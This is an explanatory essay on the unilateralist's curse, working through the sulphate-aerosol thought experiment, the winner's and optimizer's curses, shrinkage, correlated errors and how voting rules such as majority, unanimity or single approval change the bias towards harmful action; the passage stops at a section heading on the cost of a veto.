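# Differing risk estimates among experts and collective decisions to take dangerous actions

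## Decisions that need only one person to say yes

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful action too often when any one member can take it and each acts on their own estimate of its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg illustrate it with a hypothetical example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect a little sunlight back to space. Each country decides separately, and nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits of lower temperatures outweigh the drawbacks and releases the aerosols, and the global average temperature drops by almost one degree.

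A vote would have gone nineteen to one against, but the twenty countries were in effect working under a single-approval rule, where the action happens if at least one member approves. Every government in the story may have studied the question carefully and wanted the best for the world, but the doubts of the nineteen still could not affect the outcome.

### The conditions

Four things have to hold for the story to work.

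- Several actors face the same choice, and each can carry out the action alone, whatever the others think of it.
- The effects fall on everyone in the group, and often on people outside it.
- Nobody knows the true value of the action, and that value does not depend on who acts. Sulphate from a Brazilian aircraft cools the planet just as sulphate from a Japanese one does.
- Each actor forms a separate judgement and acts on it. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* stresses how much rests on this: the result concerns people who follow their own belief without allowing for what the others may have concluded.

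"Value" here means contribution to the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper that preceded the article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) deliberately define the common good loosely. It includes the wellbeing of all persons, and may also include how wellbeing is distributed or things that matter apart from anyone's wellbeing.

The problem does not require high stakes. In another of their examples, a sports team is planning a surprise party for its coach, and one player lets it slip because they think it would be more fun to tell him. The action doesn't have to be irreversible either, although that makes matters worse. When people can undo a mistake, the group still wastes effort undoing it, and members who disagree may keep reversing each other's actions.

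The number of actors matters because each additional one is another chance that somebody overestimates the value by enough to act. For sulphate aerosols, twenty is a generous count. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) asked who could bring about nearly the outcome in the story, one degree of cooling by the middle of the century. This would take one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and a fleet of a hundred or more specialised high-altitude aircraft, which do not exist today. They count ten states with the aerospace industry to build one: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. The largest corporations might also be able to afford the direct cost, tens of billions of dollars a year, but aircraft makers depend so heavily on their home governments that they would be unlikely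 to build such a fleet against official wishes. Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China could go through with it against strong opposition. They regard whether either could stop the other as unknowable in the abstract.

Ten countries could act alone if objectors merely abstain, but only two could if objectors respond with sanctions or force. In the thought experiment, the unwilling countries decline and none of them tries to stop the twentieth. More countries could probably carry out a more modest action. *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, from SRM360, an information site on reflecting sunlight, describes a lower-altitude deployment over the polar regions that could use modified aircraft. International law does not reduce the number of countries much. CFG, a European think tank, explains that states must prevent significant harm across borders, which obliges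 them to assess impacts and consult their neighbours, but that these duties do not prohibit a country from deploying alone.

A government that can act alone may also not want to. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, a 2024 explainer by Josh Horton, concludes that a rational leader is unlikely to go it alone and would more plausibly look for a coalition. The benefits of cooling are uncertain and would take years to appear, and the whole world would share them. The country that acted would immediately face the bill for the programme, trade sanctions, diplomatic isolation and conceivably military strikes. If Horton is right, the thought experiment leaves out an important restraint on unilateral action. It treats the action as worth the same to a government whoever takes it, but retaliation hits only the country that acts, so even a government that favoured cooling would prefer somebody else to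 do it. The thought experiment therefore illustrates the mechanism clearly but is a doubtful forecast of what would happen with sulphate.

### Weighing a risk against a reward

The twentieth country's yes rests on three quantities: the chance *p* that the action ends in disaster, the size *L* of the loss if it does, and the benefit *B*. The expected harm is the chance multiplied by the loss, *p* × *L*. The action looks worth taking when *B* is larger than that. The break-even probability is the chance of disaster at which the two sides are equal:

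*p*\* = *B* / *L*

Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that a cooling programme would bring benefits of $1 trillion and that a disaster would cost $100 trillion. The break-even probability is 1/100, or 1%. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 0.5% expects $0.5 trillion of harm and sees a net gain of $0.5 trillion. A government that puts it at 2% expects $2 trillion of harm and sees a net loss of $1 trillion. (The formula counts the benefit as arriving even if the disaster happens. If the disaster wipes the benefit out, the break-even probability becomes *B* / (*B* + *L*), here 0.99%. The correction matters only when the loss and the benefit are of similar size.)

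A difference in any of the three quantities can lead countries to disagree. In the table below, which again uses invented figures, countries B, C and D each differ from country A in only one number. Dollar amounts are in trillions.

| Country | Chance of disaster | Loss | Benefit | Break-even probability | Estimated net value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8% | 100 | 1 | 1% | +0.2 | acts |
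| B | 2% | 100 | 1 | 1% | −1.0 | declines |
| C | 0.8% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | −0.6 | declines |
| D | 0.8% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% | −0.3 | declines |

A, C and D agree on the chance of disaster, but C thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as A thinks, and D expects half the benefit that A does. Either difference is enough to turn a yes into a no, so only A is preparing its aircraft. If the three met and discussed only the chance of disaster, they might never discover why their decisions differed.

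An estimation error is the difference between a person's estimate of an action's value or risk and the true figure. Suppose the programme's true net value is a loss of $0.425 trillion, the average of the four estimates in the table. A's estimate is then too favourable by $0.625 trillion and D's by $0.125 trillion, while B's and C's are too pessimistic. These errors cancel exactly, so the four countries have no bias on average. The aerosols still go up, because the decision depends on A's estimate, not the average. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as a bias of the group that does not come from a bias in its members.

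How often this happens depends partly on the spread, meaning how much people's estimates differ. If all four countries' estimates had been within $0.1 trillion of the truth, none would have acted. Researchers usually give the spread as a standard deviation or, for very small probabilities, in factors of ten. It can be large among specialists even when money is at stake and everyone is studying the same piece of ground. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports that in auctions of oil-drilling rights, the highest serious bid for a tract was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest, and could be as much as 100 times. Some firms may bid low in the hope that no rival turns up, so these figures probably overstate how much the geologists themselves disagreed.

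*B* and *L* also depend partly on values. Two governments could accept the same forecast of every harvest and flood and still value them differently, without either necessarily being wrong. The mechanism above requires only that estimates differ and that the most favourable one decides the outcome. But the result can be called a mistake only if there is a true figure that the estimates miss.

### Races, recklessness and shared optimism

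Several other problems end with somebody doing something dangerous, and writers sometimes use one name for all of them.

In a race, it matters who acts. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model teams competing to build the first powerful AI, where each team has a reason to finish first and may skimp on safety to do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a similar contest between two players and presents one of its equations as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse. According to that equation, the worse a player thinks a catastrophe would be, the lower its threshold for moving first, provided that it trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's. Greater fear of catastrophe makes the player act sooner because it fears what will happen if its rival gets there first. In the climate story, by contrast, a country that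 comes to believe in a larger loss has a lower break-even probability and becomes less likely to act. The two-player model also has a second source of trouble that the climate story lacks. A catastrophe harms both players, but each counts only its own loss, whereas a planner concerned for everyone would count both. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each actor counts the whole loss.

The unilateralist's curse is separate from recklessness and greed. Bostrom and colleagues note that a self-interested decision can harm the common good because the person's interests conflict with it, or because the person overestimates their own gain. Both happen often enough, but replacing every selfish or careless member of a group with a conscientious one would remove those faults without removing the curse, since conscientious people still make estimation errors.

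Groups can also talk themselves into a risk, as each member's confidence raises the others'. Most of the group is then too optimistic, whereas in the climate story nineteen out of twenty judged correctly (if the action was in fact harmful) and said no. The 2013 working paper treats widespread optimism as a distinct problem because it would mislead even a single decision-maker. To tell the two problems apart, we can therefore ask what would happen if one member, picked at random, decided alone. If the whole group has talked itself into the action, that member will probably approve it too. If the trouble was the single-approval rule, a wrong yes becomes less likely, because it now requires this particular member to misjudge the action, rather than any one of the twenty.

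The free-driver problem comes closest to the unilateralist's curse, and its standard example is cooling the planet with sulphate. Because cooling is cheap compared with cutting emissions, the country that wants the lowest temperature has an incentive to set it for everybody, and the world ends up colder than most countries would like. The outcome resembles that of the thought experiment, but the countries can agree on all the facts and still want different temperatures.

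### From oil leases to a philosophy journal

The statistical idea is older than the name and comes from the oil business. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the American company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned the industry so little. In Thaler's retelling, they considered a tract of seabed that is worth the same to every company. Each company's experts estimate how much oil it holds. The estimates may be right on average, but some are far too high and others far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so it tends to win tracts it has overvalued. Economists call this the winner's curse. The engineers also had figures from a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid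 at least twice as much as the runner-up.

Those figures fit the theory but do not prove it. Economists who later examined the Gulf leases disagreed about how badly the companies had done. Thaler cites one analysis of 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 that found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, and another, using a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, that found the firms had made a profit. Even in the second analysis, 12 of 18 regular bidders would have earned more if they had scaled down all their bids. The theory itself was less in doubt. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical treatment of the engineers' claim, established it much more generally.

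In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same structure in organisations. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1986) starts from the fact that people who evaluate projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones, and examines how these errors combine under different arrangements of decision-makers. It compares a hierarchy, in which a project must pass every level, with a polyarchy, which is a single-approval rule because any one unit can approve a project. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz 1988) extends the comparison to committees and works out how large they should be and how much agreement they should require, given the cost of evaluating projects.

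The phrase "unilateralist's curse" was in use at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute by 2012. That year Armstrong (2012) wrote *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, a short mathematical addendum to a paper he listed as still in preparation. He already made the central point that the most optimistic agent's opinion decides whether the policy goes ahead. He also observed that policies requiring unanimity have the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic agent decides. The main paper circulated as a working paper in 2013, and *Social Epistemology* published the final version online in January 2016 (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg present the curse as a moral counterpart of the winner's curse. A bidder wants to buy only if the purchase is good for the bidder, while the unilateralist wants to act only if the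 action is good for everyone. They cite Thaler's article on auctions but nothing by Sah and Stiglitz, whose polyarchy is the arrangement under which the twenty countries were deciding.

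## Why the most favourable estimate is usually too favourable

One wrong yes out of twenty was enough to release the aerosols. Bostrom and colleagues use a small probability model to work out how often a group of careful actors will produce at least one wrong yes.

- The action has a true value *V*, which may be positive or negative.
- Each of *N* actors estimates *V* and arrives at the true value plus an error. The errors average out to zero, and one actor's error reveals nothing about another's.
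- An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero, and one actor is enough.

Suppose *V* is negative. An actor approves by mistake when its error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error larger than −*V*. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error comes out at *x* or below. One actor then correctly declines with probability *F*(−*V*). Since the errors are independent, the probability that all *N* actors decline is *F*(−*V*) multiplied by itself *N* times. In every other case somebody acts, so:

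chance of action = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

To calculate probabilities, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an action has *V* = −1, meaning it is harmful by one standard deviation. Since 84.1% of errors fall below +1, a lone actor correctly declines 84.1% of the time. The chance that two actors both decline is 0.841 × 0.841, or about 71%, and the chance that everyone declines keeps shrinking as the group grows.

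| Actors | Chance that all decline | Chance that the action happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 17.8% | 82.2% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 96.8% |

The article says the probability passes 50% at four actors, but it is 49.9% with four and passes 50% with the fifth. Each actor in the larger groups is no worse a judge than the lone actor in the top row. Even in the group of twenty, each would be right 84.1% of the time.

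The more harmful the action, the less likely it is to go ahead. With five actors, it goes ahead 84% of the time at *V* = −0.5, 11% at −2 and 0.7% at −3. The expected damage, which is this probability multiplied by the size of the harm, is greatest near *V* = −1, because less harmful actions do little damage and much more harmful ones go ahead only if somebody misjudges them very badly. With twenty actors, the maximum is at about *V* = −1.4 and is about twice as large.

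This problem does not arise with beneficial actions. At *V* = +1, a lone actor misses the opportunity 15.9% of the time, while five actors all miss it about once in 10,000 times.

### How far the highest estimate overshoots

The same reasoning shows how wrong the most favourable estimate is likely to be. The largest of *N* errors is below *x* only if all of them are, which happens with probability *F*(*x*)ᴺ. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the resulting averages for up to ten estimates, taken from a 2006 article by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. On average, the higher of two unbiased estimates is 0.56 standard deviations above the truth, the highest of five is 1.16 above, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. The same calculation gives 1.87 for twenty estimates and 2.51 for a hundred.

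A larger group can therefore know more and still act worse. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which holds that a group's pooled judgement improves as the group grows, provided that each member is right more often than not and their errors are unrelated. The average of a hundred independent estimates is typically off by only a tenth of a standard deviation, while the highest is off by two and a half.

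The overshoot grows ever more slowly as a group gets larger, because large errors quickly become rare on a bell curve. About one estimate in 6 is too high by more than one standard deviation, one in 44 by more than two, one in 740 by more than three, and one in 32,000 by more than four. To be equally likely to contain an error one standard deviation larger, a group has to grow about 7-fold, then another 17-fold, then another 43-fold.

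The overshoot is a multiple of the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the overshoot. Adding actors increases it much more slowly, and a group of ten would have to grow to between 500 and 600 to double its overshoot. The effect of the overshoot on the decision depends on how bad the action is. The table gives the chance that the action happens.

| True value | 5 actors, standard deviation 1 | 10 actors, standard deviation 1 | 5 actors, standard deviation 2 |
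|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 58% | 82% | 84% |
| −3 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 29% |

For the moderately harmful action, doubling the number of actors does about as much damage as doubling the spread of their estimates. For the very harmful action, adding five more actors changes almost nothing, and it would take about 250 actors to do as much damage as five with the wider spread. If the concern is a catastrophe that most people would recognise as one, it is more important to find out how widely the estimates differ than to count the people who could act.

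Some actors will also be better informed than others. Suppose four actors' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, and those of a fifth, less informed actor have a standard deviation of 2. At *V* = −1, the chance that at least one of the four well-informed actors wrongly approves is 9%. Adding the fifth raises it to 37%. Under a single-approval rule, the actor with the least reliable estimate tends to determine the outcome, because unreliable estimates are more likely to be far from the truth.

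### Risks that differ by factors of ten

The model so far adds errors to a value, which suits dollar amounts. It suits small probabilities less well, because people's estimates of those often differ by multiples. For example, one person might put a risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000. On a base-ten logarithmic scale, each factor of ten is one step, so 10% is −1, 1% is −2 and 0.1% is −3. The model then works as before, with values and errors measured in these steps instead of dollars.

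Suppose an experiment has a true 1% chance of disaster and the break-even probability is 0.1%. The expected harm is ten times the benefit, so the experiment should not go ahead. Ten judges estimate the risk with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between 0.1% and 10%. A judge wrongly approves the experiment if their estimate is below 0.1%, which is one standard deviation below the truth. Each judge has a 15.9% chance of making this mistake, and the chance that at least one of the ten makes it is 82%.

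The lowest of the ten estimates is typically 1.54 steps below the truth, at about 0.03%. If the benefit is $1 billion and the possible loss is $1 trillion, the judge with this estimate expects $0.3 billion of harm and concludes that the action is clearly worthwhile, when the actual expected harm is $10 billion.

Changing the spread while leaving everything else alone gives a sense of how much rides on it:

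| Spread | One judge wrongly approves | At least one of ten wrongly approves | Typical lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a factor of ten (about 3×) | 2% | 21% | 0.17% |
| One factor of ten | 16% | 82% | 0.03% |
| Two factors of ten | 31% | 98% | 0.0008% |

The slow growth of the overshoot is also less reassuring on this scale, because each standard deviation is a factor of ten. Increasing the number of judges from ten to a hundred typically lowers the lowest estimate from 0.03% to 0.003%.

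The logarithmic model puts one estimate in 44 above 100%, which is impossible for a probability. This doesn't affect wrong approvals, because they come from the low estimates, but the choice of average does matter. If we cap the impossible estimates at 100%, the plain average is nearly 8% because a few high estimates raise it, while the median stays close to the true 1%.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

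Independence is probably the model's least realistic assumption. Governments considering sulphate would consult many of the same climate models, and the judges of a laboratory experiment would have read the same papers. Shared sources like these can lead several people to make the same errors, which are called correlated errors. In the article that Ben-Haim reprints, Smith and Winkler note that different plans for developing an oil field may all rest on one estimate of how much oil is there, and that if this estimate is too high, every plan looks too good.

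Suppose the correlation between any two actors' errors is 0.5. Each error then has a shared part and a private part, with equal variance. The table below shows how often a group of five actors takes an action whose true value is −1, first when any one of them may act alone and then when they follow the average of their estimates.

| Correlation | Anyone may act | The average decides |
|---|---|---|
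| 0 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

The shared part moves all five estimates up or down together, so only the private parts can make one actor stand out from the rest. The standard deviation of the private parts is now 0.71 instead of 1, which reduces the expected overshoot of the highest estimate from 1.16 to 0.82. With this correlation, at least one of twenty actors acts wrongly 65% of the time instead of 97%, about the same rate as for six independent actors.

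As the correlation between actors' errors rises, a single-approval rule becomes less dangerous but averaging becomes less reliable. Private errors tend to cancel in an average, but an error that everybody makes remains. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of five estimates gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and adding more actors cannot bring that below 8%. At a correlation of 1, both methods give the same result as one person deciding alone.

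Shared errors are also hard to detect, because estimates that lie close together may all be nearly right or all be wrong in the same way. In the example above, a researcher who measured the disagreement among a large group of actors would find a standard deviation of 0.71 and might mistake it for the typical error, which is 1. Measured spread is therefore poor evidence of how far the group as a whole may be from the truth, although it is good evidence of how strongly the most favourable estimate will stand out.

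### Winning bids and top-ranked options

The theory of the winner's curse uses the same arithmetic. If ten companies each bid what they estimate a tract of seabed to be worth, and their estimates are unbiased, the winner overpays by 1.54 standard deviations on average. A company pays only if it wins, so it needs to know what the tract is worth given that every other company bid less. EconPort, an economics teaching site, tells bidders to assume that their estimate is the highest, because they are likely to win only if it is, and to lower it before bidding.

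Ed Capen, one of the three engineers who explained the poor returns on Gulf leases, described their method to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. He said a company should bid about 30% of what it thinks a lease is worth, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. The engineers treated the estimates as lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, as in the risk example above. A company that bids 30% of its estimate avoids overpaying if the estimate is no more than 3.3 times too high. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2.2, the highest of ten bidders' estimates is typically about 3.3 times too high.

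Capen also recalled that his company overcorrected when it first tried to stop overbidding. The research department had already cut the bids by about 30%. Working separately, the geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of success, and the geophysicists reduced the estimated size of the targets. The resulting bids were so low that the company bought nothing. A correction for selection has to be applied only once, so the people applying it need to know who else is doing so. Countries or laboratories would face the same difficulty if each added a safety margin without telling the others.

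In an auction, many people estimate the value of one thing. The optimizer's curse arises when one person estimates the values of many things and picks the one with the highest estimate. That option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Ben-Haim gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is at most as high. Its overestimate must therefore be at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The proof doesn't require a bell curve or independent errors.

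Smith and Winkler measured the effect with three options whose true values are equally spaced and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. When all three options are equally good, the true value of the chosen one is on average 0.85 below its estimate. When each is better than the next by one standard deviation, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average shortfall is still 0.54. The 2006 article gave 0.22 for that case because of a faulty simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The curse therefore fades more slowly than they first thought as the options become easier to tell apart.

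The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest estimate is not necessarily a bad decision. The mistake is to believe the estimate. If all the estimates are equally noisy, that option is still the best bet, but the analyst should expect less from it than the estimate. A unilateralist can't rely on this, because the alternative to acting is doing nothing, which has a value of zero with no error. An inflated estimate can therefore lead them to act when an accurate one would not.

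### Pulling estimates back towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the analyst would have expected before making the estimate. The result lies between the two, and statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage. With bell curves for both the true values and the errors, the formula is:

adjusted estimate = prior + *w* × (estimate − prior)

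The weight *w* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the options differ a lot and the estimates are precise, *w* is close to 1 and shrinkage hardly changes the estimates. *w* is close to 0 when the options are nearly alike and the estimates are noisy, in which case most of an option's apparent advantage is error. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage moves the noisier ones further towards the mean, which can change the ranking.

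An analyst who sees all the estimates and ranks the options by their adjusted values no longer expects the top option to turn out worse than its adjusted value. Options with an adjusted value of 0.4, for example, have true values that average 0.4, even when the analyst chooses them because that value is the highest.

For a group of unilateralists, the outcome depends heavily on the prior. If the true values of proposals like this one average zero, and both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, then *w* is one half. An actor with an estimate of +0.6 adjusts it to +0.3, which is still positive, and goes ahead. Every actor makes the same decision as it would have without the adjustment, so at least one of five actors still wrongly approves an action of value −1 in 58% of cases.

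Now suppose that proposals of this kind have an average value of −1. The estimate of +0.6 becomes −0.2, and the actor declines. The original estimate must now be above +1 for the adjusted value to be above zero, and the five actors' rate of wrong approval falls to 11%.

Shrinkage alone fails with the neutral prior because each actor sees only its own estimate, whereas the optimizer can see every score in the ranking. A unilateralist who is about to act also needs to allow for the fact that the others have probably considered the same question and declined, which means raising the threshold for acting.

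The problem with this remedy, which Ben-Haim raises, is that the priors have to come from somewhere. One answer is the hierarchical method that Gelman says both his own group and Smith and Winkler use. It uses the batch of options itself to estimate how much the options really differ, by comparing the variation among the estimates with the variation that error alone would cause. This can work for a company with hundreds of past leases. A government considering the first large-scale release of sulphate has no such batch, so its prior would be a judgement, and people could disagree about that judgement as much as they do about the action.

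Another common remedy is to estimate the winning option again using new data. The second estimate is then as likely to be too low as too high. This fails if the new estimate repeats the old one's errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation of refugee placement. Governments have used predictive models to match refugees to the cities where they are most likely to find work. Bastani and colleagues built artificial data in which no matching could do better than random assignment. They then applied a published method that uses a predictive model both to choose the placements and to estimate the benefit. The method produced spurious employment gains of around 60%.

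Training one model to choose and a separate model to evaluate would remove a bias caused purely by noise. But both models can share a bias, for example if their designers made both cautious where data are thin. The optimisation then tends to select whatever the models overrate. Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of the 55 relevant papers they sampled from the journal *Management Science* relied on this kind of model-based evaluation. Their result does not show that refugee matching fails in practice. After they shared the criticism, one of the original groups worked out estimates that do not depend on a predictive model and reported that these established real gains. Among experts, too, a second opinion corrects a selected estimate only to the extent that the errors in the two are independent.

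### Ranking the threats to humanity

Gelman recommends a plain-English introduction to the optimizer's curse by the blogger titotal. In June 2026 titotal applied the idea to lists of threats to human survival. Someone who assesses many possible threats and reports the largest will tend to have overestimated it.

To see how large the effect could be, titotal simulated an analyst who estimates the risk of extinction from each of 100 threats. The threats' true probabilities follow a power law, so higher probabilities are progressively rarer, and the most dangerous threat is typically somewhat more than 100 times as dangerous as the least. Each estimate is off by a random factor with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. In the median run, the threat the analyst ranked most dangerous was about 60,000 times less likely to cause extinction than the analyst believed.

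Most of that figure follows from taking the highest of a hundred estimates. The expected overshoot is 2.51 standard deviations, and each standard deviation is two factors of ten, so the overshoot is about five factors of ten, or 100,000. With ten threats, the same calculation gives about 1,200, close to the simulation's figure of around 1,000. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that errors are far larger than the real differences between threats.

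One critic objected that the simulated threats were too alike and the errors too large. In reply, titotal reran the model with more varied threats and reduced the standard deviation of the errors from 2 orders of magnitude to 1.5. The median overestimate fell to a factor of somewhat more than 100. Nobody can settle which inputs are right, because the true probability of human extinction from any cause has never been observable. The original figure of 2 orders of magnitude comes from disagreement among people in surveys, and an estimate that pools many people's views would contain less individual error. The simulation also leaves out correlation between the errors for different threats. A generally gloomy analyst overrates all the threats, but this does not change their ranking.

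The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, and so is a related result about threats that are not equally well understood. When titotal gave half the threats errors of one order of magnitude and the other half errors of two, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. For comparison, titotal notes that philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* puts the risk of extinction from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. Ord's figures may still be right, since a threat can top a list because it really is the worst. But an estimate that ranks high and has little evidence behind it should be discounted more than one that only ranks high.

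A single-approval rule selects in the opposite direction, so this argument is no reason to worry less about it. A ranking of dangers favours estimates of risk that are too high, while a group in which any member may act follows the lowest estimate. The danger of a technology may therefore be overstated in a published ranking and still be badly understated by the one person who decides to go ahead.

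## How decision rules and personal thresholds change the bias

The person with the lowest estimate of a risk can decide for everyone only because one approval is enough to act. A group can require more approvals, or keep the single-approval rule and have each member demand a more favourable estimate before acting. Either change prevents some harmful actions but also some good ones.

### Two reviewers

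In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz explain the trade-off using two reviewers. Each approves a given proposal with probability *p*, and neither knows what the other thinks.

If one approval is enough, the proposal passes when the first reviewer approves it, which has probability *p*. It also passes when the first rejects it and the second approves it, which has probability (1 − *p*) × *p*. Adding the two:

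single approval: *p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = *p*(2 − *p*)

If both must approve, the two probabilities multiply:

double approval: *p*²

Unless *p* is 0 or 1, *p*(2 − *p*) is larger than *p*², so the single-approval rule lets through more proposals, both good and bad. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers each approve 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, 96% of the good proposals and 51% of the bad ones pass. Requiring both approvals cuts the share of bad proposals that pass to 9%, but it also cuts the share of good ones to 64%.

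To choose between the rules, the group can ignore every proposal on which the reviewers agree, because both rules then give the same result. What matters is whether it would gain or lose, on average, by going ahead when the vote is split. Call the share of good proposals α, the benefit of a good one *B* and the loss from a bad one *L*, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that a reviewer approves a good proposal and a bad one. Single approval is better when

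α × *B* × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) > (1 − α) × *L* × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)

The two reviewers above disagree about 32% of good proposals and 42% of bad ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, a proposal that splits the vote is therefore more likely to be bad than good. When the benefit of a good proposal equals the harm from a bad one, the group should require both approvals. It should accept a single approval only if the benefit is more than about 1.3 times the harm. For dangerous actions, the potential harm is usually greater than the benefit. If it is 100 times greater, good proposals would have to outnumber bad ones by more than 130 to 1 before the group should accept a single approval.

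Many real situations mix the two rules. Ten companies might each be able to release a product without the others' agreement, while inside each company several people have to sign off. If each reviewer approves with probability *p*, and there are *n* reviewers in each of *m* organisations, the chance that at least one organisation goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵐ. With ten companies and one reviewer in each, a bad proposal gets through somewhere 97% of the time. This falls to 61% with two reviewers in each company and 24% with three. A good proposal still gets through 99.9% of the time with three, because it has ten separate chances. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation could screen proposals perfectly by stacking enough layers of this kind, and that only the cost of the reviewers prevents it. Their proof assumes that each reviewer judges independently. Three reviewers provide much less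 protection if they have read the same internal report or know what their director wants.

In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) tested the theory on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds leave unusually complete records, so he could see which shares each fund might have bought, which it bought and how they all later performed. He used descriptions by Morningstar, a company that rates funds, to work out how many managers had to agree on a purchase. As the theory predicts, funds that required more agreement bought fewer shares, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones.

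Csaszar regards this as a demanding test because share prices are nearly random, which leaves little room for a committee's structure to make a difference. However, the study is observational. The funds chose their own structures, and a cautious firm might both require more agreement and buy less for reasons unrelated to the voting rule.

### Seven rules for five judges

The next table applies different rules to the same five judges. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each judge approves if their estimate is above zero. The true value is −1 for the harmful action and +1 for the beneficial one.

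| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead | Beneficial action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One named person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any one may act | 58% | 99.99% |
| At least two must approve | 18% | 99.7% |
| Majority | 3% | 97% |
| At least four must approve | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |
| The average of the estimates decides | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Letting one person, named in advance, decide for the group removes the bias towards action, since that person is as likely to reject a good action as to approve a bad one. It doesn't matter how the group picks the person; Bostrom and colleagues use the example of the tallest member. But a group of five then ignores four of its members' opinions and has no protection against the decider's mistakes.

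A majority vote uses all five opinions, and Condorcet's jury theorem explains why it does much better. Each judge is right 84% of the time, but a majority of three such judges is right 93% of the time, a majority of five 97%, and a majority of eleven 99.6%.

The average does slightly better still because it takes account of how strongly each judge feels, which a vote discards. Majority rule, however, is less sensitive to outliers, since one absurdly high estimate can pull the average above zero but counts as only one vote.

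The theorem works in reverse if each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose all five judges rely on a climate model that overstates the value of the harmful action by 1.5, in addition to their private errors. A judge deciding alone approves the action 69% of the time. Majority voting approves it 83% of the time and averaging the judges' estimates 87%, because pooling reduces the private errors but not the shared one. Requiring all five to approve lowers the figure to 16%. A unanimity rule is wasteful when errors are independent, but it may be the only one of these rules that offers much protection against shared optimism.

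In their 1988 article on committees, Sah and Stiglitz find that the best level of agreement to require depends on how common bad proposals are, how much is at stake in each direction and how often members make each type of mistake. For the five judges in the table, a yes vote is 5.3 times as likely for the beneficial action as for the harmful one (84.1% against 15.9%), and a no vote is 5.3 times as likely for the harmful one. Each no vote therefore cancels a yes vote. A vote of three to two in favor leaves one yes, which multiplies the odds that the action is beneficial by 5.3. A vote of four to one leaves three, which multiplies the odds by 5.3³, or about 149.

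A majority is therefore the best voting rule when harmful and beneficial proposals carry equal weight, where weight is frequency multiplied by stakes. If the harmful ones outweigh the beneficial ones by ten to one, a three-to-two vote isn't strong enough evidence, and the group should require four approvals. It should require all five only if the ratio exceeds about 150 to 1. Single approval is the best of these rules only if beneficial proposals outweigh harmful ones by about 150 to 1, which is an odd assumption for actions that people consider dangerous.

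Sah and Stiglitz also find that a larger committee should require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. If members make both types of mistake equally often, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as they become better judges. A demanding supermajority is therefore easiest to justify for a small group of mediocre judges who see mostly bad proposals.

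### What a veto costs

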